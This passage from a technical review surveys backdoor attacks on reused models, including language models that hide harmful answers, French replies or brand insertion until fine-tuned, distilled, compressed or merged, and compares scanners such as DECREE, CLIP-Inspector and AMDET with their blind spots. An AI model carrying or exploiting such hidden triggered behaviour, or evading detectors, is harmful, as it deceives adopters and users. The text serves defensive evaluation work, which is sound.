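Cui and colleagues tracked several backdoors through two rounds of fine-tuning. The attacker aimed to make a language model refuse to answer when asked to judge whether a text was positive or negative. The adopter first fine-tuned the model on clean examples of the same task, as someone who suspected a backdoor might, and then on programming and mathematics. The table shows the ASR for the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

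| Attack | At release | After clean examples of the same task | After programming and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words as the trigger | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Trigger optimised for success at release | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| Direct edit of the weights (BadEdit) | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Two of these attacks had the same perfect score at release, so no one could have predicted from that score that one would lose most of its strength and the other would lose none.

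Cui and colleagues also report persistence, which is the final ASR divided by the ASR at release. BadEdit's persistence is 100%, even though the attack succeeds only about half the time.

A backdoor does not always keep fading from one round to the next. In Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, the success rate of the second attack in the table fell from 100% to 4% after the first round, then rose to 17% after the second. All the rates are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 test inputs, but a 13-point rise is probably too large to be due to chance. An adopter who tested only after the first round would have found the model nearly harmless.

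P-Trojan's near-perfect persistence depends partly on how the adopter trains the model. In the second round, Cui and colleagues mixed in some clean examples of the original task, a common technique called replay that stops a model from forgetting what it knew. With replay, P-Trojan's ASR in Qwen2.5 was 100% and accuracy on the original task was about 88%. Without it, ASR dropped to 67% and accuracy to about 81%. An adopter who tries to preserve the model's skill at the original task may well preserve the backdoor too.

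The last two rows of the distillation table show backdoors that survive in a different way. Lee and colleagues' attack, DAR, ties the backdoor to patterns that already occur in ordinary photographs, so distillation trains the student on these patterns and the teacher's corrupted outputs for them. DAR kept at least 94.83% of its success in two teacher-student pairs, and it reached 100% when the adopter distilled on COCO photographs instead of ImageNet.

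DAR failed completely in one case, when the adopter distilled on 50 ImageNet classes that did not include the target. The ASR was 0.00%, compared with 94.68% and 99.96% for the two versions when the target was among the 50. If the student in the first case no longer had an output for the target class, the test does not apply to it, and the pattern might still make it classify pictures as some other class.

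De Muri and colleagues built a comparable attack for language models, using a trigger made of words that are common in the data the adopter is likely to use. They tested two target behaviours, answering harmful requests and answering in French. The table shows how often student models distilled on Alpaca did each, first without the trigger and then with it.

| Teacher and student | Harmful answers | Answers in French |
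|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 45.3% → 63.3% | 1.7% → 49.7% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 5.1% → 25.3% | 1.9% → 62.8% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 21.1% → 20.7% | 3.3% → 68.6% |

The French column is clear evidence that a backdoor can pass into a student. The other column is harder to interpret. The Mistral student gave harmful answers just as often without the trigger, so it shows no sign of a backdoor, although its safety training had evidently weakened. The trigger added only 18 points to reach the Qwen student's 63.3%, so the attack was weaker than that figure suggests.

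### Attacks that appear only after the change

A low score at release is most misleading for a dormant backdoor, which has little or no effect until the model is adapted. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *BADBONE*, using prompt learning on image classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The adopter assigns ten of the existing output labels to ten new classes, then trains a border of pixels that is added to each picture so that the model outputs the right label. The model's weights don't change. The table gives results for ResNet50, a standard image network, after the border is trained.

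| Adopter's task | ASR, clean model | ASR, backdoored model | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 12.44% | 98.66% | 51.58% | 91.04% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 22.96% | 99.19% | 57.91% | 93.16% |
| Satellite pictures (EuroSAT) | 10.68% | 96.92% | 75.68% | 95.48% |

The accuracy columns show that the backdoored model does the adopter's task far better than the clean one, because the attacker had already trained it on similar pictures. This is as worrying as the attack, since someone who tried both models and kept the more accurate one would always choose the backdoored model.

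Before prompt learning, the model backdoored for CIFAR-10 gave the attacker's label to 0.10% of triggered ImageNet pictures, the same rate as a clean model and the share of pictures that belongs to any one of the 1,000 classes. A check on the original task would therefore miss the backdoor. Comparing this rate with the 98.66% measured with the border does not isolate the border's effect, because that test also used CIFAR-10 pictures instead of ImageNet ones and ten possible labels instead of 1,000.

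Some of the paper's supporting figures for the backdoored model may also be copies of the clean model's figures. The paper gives both versions of ResNet50 an error rate of 24.16% on triggered ImageNet pictures, but elsewhere it reports that the backdoored version got about 28% of ordinary ImageNet pictures wrong. It would be strange for the trigger to make the model more accurate. The high scores after prompt learning do not depend on these figures, but the test that produced the 0.10% should be rerun before anyone relies on it.

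Ordinary fine-tuning activates the backdoor planted by Poison-then-Hide, an attack by Jin and colleagues. On RESISC, the released ResNet50 had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.01%, which rose to 87.05% after the adopter fine-tuned the whole model on clean photographs. Across the models and datasets they tried, the ASR rose by an average of 57 percentage points, and the final ASR was as high as 97%.

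Here the two scores do come from the same task, but the released model could not yet do it. It classified 2.09% of the aerial photographs correctly, no better than guessing, and fine-tuning raised this to 92.87%. An ASR measured on a model that is guessing gives almost no information about the model the adopter will eventually use. An evaluator can spot this problem without knowing anything about the attack by reporting clean accuracy next to every ASR.

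Fine-tuning only a small part of the model may be enough to activate the backdoor. In a single run with LoRA, the adopter updated 2.54% of the parameters of a small image network, and the ASR on images of house numbers was 54.98%. CLIP was harder to attack than ResNet50. When the attacker prepared the model with RESISC and the adopter fine-tuned it on a different set of aerial photographs, the flip rate (the share of pictures from other classes that the trigger moves into the target class) was 87.46% for ResNet50 and 48.91% for CLIP (plus or minus 17.34 points over five runs). The CLIP model in this test was an image encoder already fine-tuned for ImageNet classification, so the result may not hold for OpenAI's original CLIP.

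The backdoor could also come back after an attempt to remove it. When Jin and colleagues pruned the fine-tuned ResNet50, its ASR fell to 20.13%, but its accuracy fell to 61.69%. Further training, which an adopter would naturally do to repair the accuracy, brought accuracy back to 92.38% but also raised the ASR to 47.63%. A repair method based on distillation got the ASR below 4% in every case, but further fine-tuning raised it again, to 47.49% in the worst case. An adopter who cleans a model and then continues to train it needs to test it again afterwards.

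### Compression and merging

Compression can trigger hidden behaviour in a model, although adopters often assume it leaves behaviour largely unchanged. In *ALL-IN-ONE*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) built language models that behave normally until somebody compresses or merges them. They tested 13 methods on four models with three kinds of hidden behaviour, giving 156 combinations. Before any change, the hidden behaviour appeared in at most 6% of tests. Afterwards, it appeared in more than 20% of tests in 137 of the 156 combinations.

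Only one of the three behaviours, answering in Chinese, is a backdoor with a trigger in the prompt. The other two, answering harmful requests and inserting a brand name into answers, need no trigger once the adopter has changed the model. This table gives the share of triggered prompts that got a Chinese answer under some of the methods.

| Change by the adopter | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
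| None | 0% | 3% |
| 4-bit quantization (NF4) | 95% | 73% |
| 4-bit quantization (GGUF) | 78% | 38% |
| Pruning 20% of the weights (Wanda) | 46% | 50% |
| Removing three layers (LaCo) | 8% | 26% |
| Merging with another model (Task Arithmetic) | 94% | 93% |

Without the trigger, these models gave Chinese answers to at most 2% of prompts, except for Qwen3 with three layers removed, which did so for 10%, so compression damage alone does not explain the results. The evidence is weaker for harmful requests because the main comparison is with an untouched model before compression, and compression might also weaken the safety training of a model without a backdoor.

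Small differences in settings had large effects. GPTQ, like some other quantization methods, uses a sample of text to decide how to round the weights. The brand name appeared in 16% of Llama's answers when the sample came from one public collection, and in 82% to 95% when it came from three others. With pruning, the name appeared in 2% of answers after 10% of the weights were removed, 47% after 20% and 98% after 30%. A test of one 4-bit version is poor evidence about another 4-bit version of the same model, so the evaluator has to test the exact file that will run.

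The behaviour also appeared after compression with six methods that the attacker had not prepared for. Five of them activated it in 96% to 99% of answers, and the sixth in 15%. In a preliminary experiment, Zhan and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning could also activate the hidden behaviour instead of removing it.

### Effects on tasks the attacker did not choose

All these attacks aim at an outcome the attacker wants, but a backdoor can also disturb a task the attacker never considered. The earlier cat-and-dog classifier with an aeroplane backdoor was a hypothetical example. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in text in *The Ripple Effect*.

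Researchers planted backdoors in four language models, including BERT and GPT-2. In one, a politician's surname made the model classify film reviews as negative, with an attack success rate close to 100%. The researchers then reused each model for a different task, as an adopter would, by freezing its weights and training a new classifier on its output. One task was to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, such as company, artist and animal. The classifier built on BERT labelled 6.09% of clean entries "animal", but 99.88% when the surname replaced the first word of each entry.

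The ordinary ASR cannot measure this harm because the attacker's target, "negative", is not one of the 14 categories. A substitute target might be even more misleading. With "company" as the target, the ASR would be 0.11%, lower than the 3.98% for clean entries, and the model would look safe.

Zhang and colleagues therefore compare the whole spread of answers. If P(x) is the share of triggered inputs that the classifier puts in class x, and Q(x) is the share of clean inputs, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

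$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. For the encyclopedia test, the "animal" term is 0.9988 × ln(0.9988/0.0609), or about 2.79, and the other categories contribute almost nothing. The paper reports a total of 2.7886. When the attacker's target was "positive" instead, the divergence was 0.9628.

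The size of the divergence is hard to compare across tasks. If the trigger sends every input to a class that normally gets a share q of the inputs, the divergence is −ln q. That is only 0.69 in a task with two equally common classes, but about 2.8 when the class is as rare as "animal" was here. The divergence is infinite if the trigger produces a class that never occurs on clean inputs.

A more serious weakness is that the measure compares only the total number of inputs given each label. If a trigger made a classifier label every cat a dog and every dog a cat, and the test set had equal numbers of each, the divergence would be zero even though every answer was wrong. The evaluator should also report the share of inputs whose label changes and the accuracy with the trigger present.

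The other tasks showed similar effects. In a test of whether sentences were grammatical, the classifier labeled most triggered sentences acceptable when the attacker's target had been "positive" and unacceptable when it had been "negative". A classifier that identified gender in text mostly answered "female" with either target. The surname might also sway a clean model. That could affect the gender results, but it can hardly explain why nearly every encyclopedia entry was classified as an animal.

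Attackers don't want this side effect, because strange answers may lead an adopter to investigate. Zhang and colleagues found that an attacker can reduce it without knowing the adopter's task, while the original backdoor keeps working. Normal results on unrelated tasks are therefore weak evidence that a model is clean.

### What the attacker has to foresee

The studies make different assumptions about how much the attacker knows in advance, and an adopter can use these assumptions to judge which attacks are realistic.

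| Study | Adopter's change | What the attacker has to foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Repeated fine-tuning | Nothing about the later tasks |
| Lee and colleagues | Distillation of image classifiers | That the adopter's pictures will include the pattern and the target class |
| De Muri and colleagues | Distillation of language models | The dataset, or one with similar text |
| Yang and colleagues | Prompt learning | The method, the task and which old labels stand for the new ones |
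| Jin and colleagues | Fine-tuning | The type of task and the target class |
| Zhan and colleagues | Compression or merging | The broad kinds of change, but not which one the adopter will choose |
| Zhang and colleagues | New classifier on a frozen model | Nothing, since the attacker does not intend the effect |

P-Trojan's attacker does not foresee the programming and mathematics in the first row, but Cui and colleagues always measured success on the attacker's original task. The result matters to an adopter who still uses the model for that task, but it does not show that the trigger would affect the model's programs or calculations.

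In language-model distillation, the attack was much less effective when the attacker wrongly guessed which dataset the adopter would use. In De Muri and colleagues' tests, 23.9% of triggered harmful requests succeeded when the attacker prepared for Alpaca and the adopter used it. The rate fell to 7.8% when the adopter instead used ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations, and to 8.9% with a set of programming tasks. Neither of these lower rates is evidence of a backdoor, because students of a clean teacher gave harmful answers about 10% of the time. An attacker who prepared for all three datasets reached 59.9% on ShareGPT, and popular public datasets are not hard to guess.

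BadBone needs only a rough match between the attacker's pictures and the adopter's. An attacker who prepared with STL10, another set of everyday photographs, reached 97.64% attack success on CIFAR-10. One who prepared with photographs of faces reached 79.26%, but the adopted model then classified only 11.50% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, so most adopters would discard it. The attack also reached 97.28% with a different kind of learned prompt, a fixed patch instead of a border. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* points out that the adopter has to follow the provider's recommended assignment of labels, and that researchers know of no case in a deployed system. Yang and colleagues expect the attack to work on CLIP's image encoder but have not tested it.

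Poison-then-Hide has a similar limit. When the attacker prepared for photographs of house numbers and the adopter fine-tuned on house numbers, the flip rate was 45.22%. When the same fine-tuned models were tested on handwritten digits, the flip rate fell to 1.07%, although they still classified 89.18% of the digits correctly. The classes were the same ten digits in both cases, so the attack needed similar-looking images as well as matching labels.

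## Testing a model when the trigger is unknown

The exposure tests described so far add a known trigger to the input and measure the effect. Someone who has just downloaded a checkpoint does not know of any trigger, so they cannot run these tests. They can still measure clean accuracy, check which of their system's inputs could carry a trigger, and compare the checkpoint with the model it supposedly derives from.

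Testers can search for an input that acts like a trigger. This usually requires the model's weights, because the search uses the network's gradients to improve a candidate trigger step by step. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* points out that people defending systems built on CLIP often lack the weights, the gradients and clean test data. For instance, a company that buys image search as a service would have to ask the provider to search for triggers.

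### Searching for a trigger in an image encoder

Older tools that search for triggers work on classifiers. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign other images to that class, and it flags the model if one class needs an unusually small patch. An encoder has no classes, so an auditor would have to train a classifier on its embeddings and scan that classifier.

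In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) showed how scanning classifiers for backdoors can fail. They backdoored an encoder with a picture of the digit 1 as the target, trained three classifiers on the encoder, and scanned each classifier with Neural Cleanse and ABS.

| Classifier's task | Neural Cleanse score (flags above 2) | ABS score (flags above 0.88) |
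|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| Everyday objects (STL-10) | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 1.49 | 0.36 |

Both tools flagged the house-number classifier but did not flag the other two, whose data did not contain the target. The trigger could still have been harmful in those two. Feng and colleagues give no success rate for them in this experiment. In another experiment with a digit 1 as the target, they report a 99.9% success rate on STL-10, but they do not explain what counts as success in a task with no digits.

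Their own tool, DECREE, scans the encoder directly. It relies on the tendency of a backdoored encoder to give every triggered picture nearly the same embedding. In one backdoored encoder, the trigger raised the average cosine between 1,024 random pictures from 0.24 to 0.99. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised it only from 0.22 to 0.29. DECREE searches for the smallest patch that has this effect:

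$$\min_{m,t}\ \lVert m\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p,q}\cos\left(f_V(x'_p),f_V(x'_q)\right)>0.99,\qquad x'=(1-m)\,x+m\,t$$

Here t is the patch's pattern and m is the share of each pixel that the pattern replaces, so $\lVert m\rVert_1$ measures the patch's size. A large enough patch works even on a clean encoder, because covering every picture completely makes them all identical. DECREE therefore flags an encoder only if the patch it finds is smaller than 10% of the maximum size.

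To use DECREE, an auditor needs the encoder's weights and a set of unlabelled pictures, which do not have to come from the encoder's training data. Scanning a small encoder took 15 to 20 seconds. DECREE caught 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 2 of 111 clean ones. The three it missed were all CLIP encoders whose attacker had used captions as the target.

These rates apply to strong backdoors, because Feng and colleagues kept only encoders on which the attack had clearly worked. For attacks with a picture as the target, they required a success rate of at least 99%. They add that DECREE may miss stealthier attacks and triggers that cover the whole picture, and that it does not look for text triggers.

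### Searching for a trigger in a finished classifier

An encoder scan would also miss Bai and colleagues' version of BadCLIP, which works through an added prompt network. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built for this case, which examines the complete classifier a provider delivers, including the prompt network.

For each class c, CLIP-Inspector looks for faint noise $\delta_c$ that moves a set D of unrelated pictures into that class. It does this by maximising the average margin between class c and its strongest competitor:

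$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\left[s(x+\delta_c,c)-\max_{k\ne c}s(x+\delta_c,k)\right]$$

A class is suspicious if the noise works on many new pictures and the search achieves a large margin. CLIP-Inspector combines these two measures into one score per class and flags the model if the highest score is at least two standard deviations above the mean. In tests on BadCLIP, the reconstructed noise succeeded on 91.09% of pictures for the true target and on an average of 4.62% for other classes.

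To run CLIP-Inspector, an auditor needs the model's weights, 1,000 unlabelled pictures and a list of possible target classes. A scan of 50 classes took less than an hour on one A100 graphics processor. Jindal and colleagues tested it on 40 backdoored models and 10 clean ones. It missed two of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged one clean model. All three errors were on tasks whose classes are hard to tell apart, such as types of aircraft. With only 10 clean models, the Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 2% to 40%.

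The list of classes limits what the scan can show. In these tests, the list always included the attacker's target class, but an auditor who has an encoder and no classifier would have to guess which classes to list. An adopter who lists the classes of their own classifier learns only about that classifier.

The scoring rule also fails when there are few classes. Among K standardised scores, the highest possible value is $\sqrt{K-1}$, so a classifier with only "tumour" and "no tumour" can never score above 1 and will always pass. An auditor could add unrelated class names, since CLIP accepts any caption, but would first need to check that the scan still detects known backdoors.

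### Searching for a trigger in a text encoder

Text is harder to search than images because a word, unlike a pixel, cannot be changed gradually. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore searches for a vector instead of a word. A text encoder first converts each word, or part of a word, into a vector. The paper's tool, AMDET, inserts one extra vector near the start of ordinary captions and adjusts it until the encoder reacts as it would to a trigger.

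In a backdoored encoder, the trigger dominates the processing of the whole caption, and the output vectors for the other words become very similar to one another. AMDET looks for an inserted vector that has this effect and also moves the caption's embedding away from its original position. The search also favours vectors that make the encoder's output differ from that of an "anchor", a related model that the auditor assumes is clean. AMDET flags the encoder if the vector it finds meets three conditions:

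- In at least 99% of test captions, the average cosine between the output vectors is above 0.8.
- In at least 95% of them, the cosine between the new embedding and the original one is below zero.
- The search's loss, plotted around the vector, is shaped like a bowl, with at least 80% of the curvature measurements positive.

The auditor needs the weights, about 4,000 captions and the anchor, but does not need to know the trigger, target or training data. Scans averaged under six minutes on one RTX 4090 GPU.

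Wang and colleagues tested AMDET on 3,600 fine-tuned models, half of them backdoored. It detected 88.89% of the backdoored models, with an F1 score of 89.90% (F1 combines the share of backdoored models detected with the share of alarms that are correct). The false-alarm rates in this table are calculated from the published figures, assuming each test used equal numbers of clean and backdoored models.

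| Model family | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91% | 13% |
| LongCLIP, a version for longer captions | 96% | 13% |
| SigLIP, a similar model with a different training objective | 79% | 0% |

AMDET's false-alarm rate may be higher for CLIP. In a separate experiment with apparently the same settings, only 75.65% of the models it flagged were backdoored. If that experiment also used equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, AMDET flagged about 31% of the clean ones.

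In all the backdoors in these tests, the trigger sent any text to a single target. In Struppek and colleagues' style attack, the other words in the prompt have to keep much of their meaning, so AMDET might well miss that kind of backdoor.

### Natural backdoor features and the clean reference

AMDET checks the shape of the loss because clean models can also contain something that behaves like a backdoor. When Wang and colleagues ran the search on OpenAI's own CLIP text encoder, they found a vector that made Stable Diffusion produce very similar pictures whatever the other words in the prompt were. They call this a natural backdoor feature and attribute it to a built-in weakness of the model, not to tampering. The vector may not match any real word, so the finding does not show that a user could cause the effect by typing.

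The bowl test only partly separates natural features from planted ones. When Wang and colleagues lowered its threshold from 80% to 60%, AMDET detected every backdoored model in that experiment, but only 63.43% of its alarms were correct. With a threshold of 90%, it detected 90.11% of the backdoored models, and 78.41% of its alarms were correct.

Many experiments use OpenAI's CLIP as the clean reference. "Clean" here means that nobody is known to have planted a backdoor in the model, but some inputs may still be able to take control of it. An auditor should therefore run the same scan on the reference as on the downloaded model. If a similar feature appears in both, it is not evidence that somebody tampered with the download, but an attacker may still be able to exploit it. Reporting only the differences between the two models would hide this weakness.

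The reference could also contain a real backdoor, for example from poisoned captions on the web. If a fine-tuned copy inherited the backdoor, both models would react to the trigger in the same way. AMDET would probably miss it, because the method depends heavily on differences from the anchor. When Wang and colleagues removed the anchor from the search, AMDET detected none of the backdoored models.

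### Comparing weights with a known base model

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looks for text triggers in language models without running the suspect model. The idea is that training a model to react to a particular word must change the model in a way that affects that word unusually strongly.

Let ΔW be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted one, and let $x_k$ be the vector that represents word k when it reaches that matrix. The auditor obtains $x_k$ by running the base model. For a single matrix, the method computes

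$$\sigma(k)=\lVert\Delta W\,x_k\rVert,\qquad z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of σ(k) when the auditor compares clean fine-tuned models with one another. The second step is essential because all fine-tuning affects some words more than others. Suppose the change has a size of 0.30 for one word and 0.10 for another. If the clean models average 0.28 for the first word, with a standard deviation of 0.04, its z is only 0.5. If they average 0.02 for the second, with a standard deviation of 0.01, its z is 8, and that word is the suspect.

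The auditor needs the suspect model's weights, the base model, at least five clean fine-tuned versions of that base, and one more to serve as the trusted model. The clean versions can be fine-tuned on a different task.

Khilar tested the method on backdoors that make a model agree with a user's wrong answer. In all 14 ordinary cases, the top-ranked candidate was part of the real trigger phrase. These cases cover two small models and only six different phrases, so they are weaker evidence than 14 unrelated backdoors would be. An auditor can use a recovered word in the exposure tests.

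The method evidently finds a trace of the training, which may remain after the backdoor is gone, so a match alone does not measure exposure. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its base value, the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time. In another model, the method identified the trigger even though the backdoor had stopped working.

The largest model in these tests had half a billion parameters, and every model learned the same artificial task, answering questions about capital cities. Attackers who knew the method could hide the trigger from it without weakening the backdoor. Khilar also cites TrojAI, a research programme on backdoor detection, which concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models and is much less reliable on large, complex ones. No one has yet tried the method on CLIP. It might work on the text encoder, but the image encoder has no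 vocabulary of possible patches to rank.

### What a clean scan supports

How much reassurance a clean scan gives depends on two rates. If a tool flags a share r of backdoored models and a share f of clean ones, a clean result changes the odds that a model is backdoored as follows:

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{1-r}{1-f}$$

For AMDET on CLIP, r is about 0.91 and f about 0.13, so a clean result cuts the odds of a backdoor to about a tenth of what they were. An adopter who thought 1% of such checkpoints had a backdoor could lower that estimate to about 0.1%. An alarm would raise the estimate from 1% to only about 7%, because clean models are so much more common that they would produce most of the alarms.

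This calculation assumes that real backdoors resemble those in the tests. The share of real backdoors that AMDET cannot recognise is unknown. If it were half, and AMDET flagged those models no more often than clean ones, a clean result would lower the estimate from 1% to only about 0.6%.

Some backdoors escape the available tools. Jin and colleagues found that six of seven defences did not reliably stop a dormant backdoor, although an adapted version of CLIP-Inspector worked on their CLIP models. *Low-ASR Backdoors* reports that tools tuned to strong backdoors can miss those with low success rates.

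Khilar reviews proofs, some of which rest on standard cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can build backdoors into certain kinds of network that are undetectable even to an auditor who has all the weights. No practical scan can therefore guarantee that it will find every backdoor. The proofs concern attackers who construct the weights directly, so they may not apply to backdoors that come from training on poisoned data.

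A clean scan shows only that one tool found no trigger of the kind it looks for in the model component and version it examined. It does not establish that the attack success rate is zero, so an evaluator should not record it as zero.

### Testing the detector on the intended use

A detector's published error rates may not hold for the adopter's system. Neural Cleanse and ABS gave different results for three classifiers built on the same encoder. Scanning the encoder also cannot find a backdoor in a prompt network that the adopter adds later.

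How well a defense works also depends on how the adopter trains the model. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested six filters that look for poisoned examples in an adopter's own dataset. The adopter kept the encoder frozen and trained only a small classifier on top. After filtering, the attacks still succeeded on 39% to 92% of triggered images. Most of these filters assume that poisoned examples form a separate group in the network's internal representations. That was true when they trained the whole network, but with a frozen encoder the poisoned examples mixed with the clean ones.

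Those examples were in the adopter's data, not in the checkpoint, but a tool for repairing models had a similar problem with poisoned encoders. It removes the parts of a network that could react most strongly to a change in the input. The trigger tended to activate these parts in a classifier trained from scratch, but in a poisoned encoder the researchers found no clear link between how strongly a part could react and whether the trigger activated it.

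An adopter with enough resources can measure the detector's error rates for their own use. They can plant known backdoors in copies of the base model, put these copies and some clean ones through the intended adaptation, and scan the adapted models. The backdoors should include weak ones and ones that appear only after adaptation, since a test limited to strong backdoors would overstate what the detector can find. The adopter should also scan their own model again after adapting it, because a clean scan of the downloaded file does not cover the changed weights.

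## Designing a full evaluation of a reused model

A company that puts one checkpoint to several uses needs a separate test for each use and a sensible way to decide from the results. Adopters who know of an attack on their checkpoint can test that attack directly. Most know of none, but they can plant published attacks in copies of the clean base model and run those copies in their own systems. The results show how much harm such a backdoor would do in each use if the checkpoint had one. They don't show whether it has one, which scanning tools are meant to check.

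The six-step protocol below combines steps from published work with proposals that extend that work. The protocol as a whole is untested.

| Step | What the evaluator does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the present and plausible uses of the checkpoint | Proposal, using DIFE's classes of output |
| 2 | Decide which tests apply to each attack | Published (DIFE) |
| 3 | Run a clean and a poisoned model, each with and without the trigger | Partly published (DIFE usually compares two of the four runs) |
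| 4 | Repeat with other candidate pools, queries and training seeds | Published for seeds, proposal for pools and queries |
| 5 | Repeat steps 2 to 4 after each planned adaptation | Proposal, prompted by backdoors that appear after adaptation |
| 6 | Report every cell, with intervals, and keep "not applicable" and "not tested" apart from zero | Published (DIFE), except for the intervals |

### Listing the uses

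The evaluator's list of uses starts with the systems that already load the checkpoint. For each system, the evaluator notes which of the model's outputs it uses, who can supply its inputs and what decisions it makes. Some uses are easy to miss because the checkpoint is inside another product, such as an image generator that contains CLIP's text encoder.

A use is plausible if it would take little extra work. A team that has stored image embeddings for product tagging already has most of what it needs for search by picture, so someone will probably build it. The evaluator can look for gaps in the list by checking whether it covers all three of CLIP's outputs. A vision-language model needs its own entry because it uses more detailed features than a classifier does.

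Step 2 then removes the tests that do not apply to each attack, which takes no computing.

### Clean controls and repeated runs

Step 5 also applies to the clean model. If the adopter plans to fine-tune the checkpoint, the clean twin has to go through the same fine-tuning. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) examined BackdoorBench, a public benchmark that lacked this control. BackdoorBench rates methods for removing backdoors from image classifiers, partly by how much clean accuracy the model loses, but it measured that loss only on poisoned models.

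For three of the sixteen attacks, a configuration setting kept the learning rate from decreasing during training, which left the poisoned models less accurate than they should have been. Further training during the repair then raised their accuracy, which made the repair itself appear to improve the models. For one of these attacks, WaNet, Xu and colleagues ran three repair methods on a twin trained with at most ten poisoned images. Its accuracy rose by an average of 1.84 percentage points. When they corrected the setting and trained a new twin, accuracy fell by 0.78 points.

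BackdoorBench's rating counts any such gain as zero loss, which hid the warning sign. An exposure matrix should therefore keep negative values too, because a trigger that seems to make its target less likely may indicate a fault in the test.

The control also needs checking. Xu and colleagues accept a twin only if the attack succeeds on it less than 5% of the time, although a test with a higher chance level would need a different limit. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the study of language models that run commands, leaves out tasks that might provoke the attacker's behaviour without the trigger, such as requests to download something. It also scores the clean models on the test sets for both of its triggers.

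For step 4, the safest way to repeat the experiment is to rerun all of it, including the poisoning, the clean twin and any adaptation. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a paper on attempts to bypass chatbots' safeguards, recommends reporting the variation across complete runs. It advises readers to treat differences between success rates as descriptive if that variation isn't reported.

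The evaluation should also plant its attacks in the architecture that the adopter will run. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026), the WaNet attack succeeded on 98.5% of images with a standard convolutional network and on 22.12% with a small vision transformer, the type of network in the CLIP models that DIFE covers. Xiang and colleagues note that exposure may also change with the retrieval system, the image generator, the candidate lists and the users' queries. An adopter can reduce that uncertainty by taking queries from its own logs and testing collections of at least two sizes.

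### One company with three uses

Suppose an online marketplace uses one CLIP checkpoint to tag sellers' photographs with product categories, answer typed searches and pick the best of several generated images for advertisements. Suppose also that tagging makes up 70% of the decisions, search 25% and image choice 5%.

The exposure values in the table are changes that Xiang and colleagues measured with aeroplanes as the target, so they are only substitutes for the marketplace's own measurements. For tagging, the value is the poisoned model's result on triggered pictures minus the clean model's (0.9998 − 0.0988). For search, it is the change in how often a target comes first. For image choice, it is the difference between the poisoned selector and a clean one, so it includes any drift.

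| | BadEncoder (image trigger) | BadTextTower (text trigger) |
|---|---|---|
| Native score | 0.9998 | 0.991 |
| Product tagging, 70% of decisions | +0.901 | Not applicable |
| Text search, 25% | Not tested | +0.525 |
| Choosing generated images, 5% | Not applicable | +0.752 |
| Plain average of the measured uses | 0.901 | 0.639 |
| Worst case | 0.901 | 0.752 |
| Weighted by share of all decisions | 0.631 to 0.881 | 0.169 |

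The marketplace writes the category captions itself, so a text trigger cannot enter the tagging system. BadEncoder could reach the search system through a seller's patched photograph, and DIFE does not clearly test this route. The weighted figure for BadEncoder is 0.631 if search is not exposed and 0.881 if it is fully exposed.

The two attacks have almost the same native scores, but one threatens tagging and the other threatens search and advertising, so someone who saw only these scores would not know which system to protect.

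The plain average depends on how the company counts its uses. If it counted website search and app search separately, BadTextTower's average would fall from 0.639 to 0.601 without any change in the systems. BadEncoder's average is higher, but it comes from a single test.

The worst case is a better basis for a cautious decision because counting a use twice does not affect it. However, the worst case depends on the metric. If the marketplace judged search by the first five results instead of the first one, BadTextTower's search value would be 1.000, and search would replace image choice as the worst use. The worst case also tends to rise with the number of tests. In 20 tests of a harmless model, each with 100 inputs and a 10% chance level, the highest rate would typically be about 16%.

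BadTextTower's weighted figure of 0.169 estimates the share of all decisions that would shift to the target if every input carried the trigger. This figure can understate the risk, because an attacker has no reason to spread their effort in proportion to the company's traffic and could concentrate on search. It is more informative to report that the attack can reach 30% of decisions and that its weighted exposure within those is 0.563.

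Each measured value also needs a confidence interval. The search result comes from 105 hits in 200 queries, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 46% to 59%. This interval does not account for the differences between aeroplanes in COCO and the marketplace's own products.

### From exposure to risk

Exposure describes what happens once the trigger is in the input. Risk also depends on whether an attacker can get it there, how many times they can try and how much each success costs. A rough estimate of the expected loss from use i is

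$$R_i=b\,n_i\,e_i\,c_i$$

Here b is the probability that the checkpoint has the backdoor, $n_i$ is the number of triggered inputs in a month, $e_i$ is the exposure and $c_i$ is the cost of one hit. Since b is the same for all the uses, it doesn't affect which use is riskiest.

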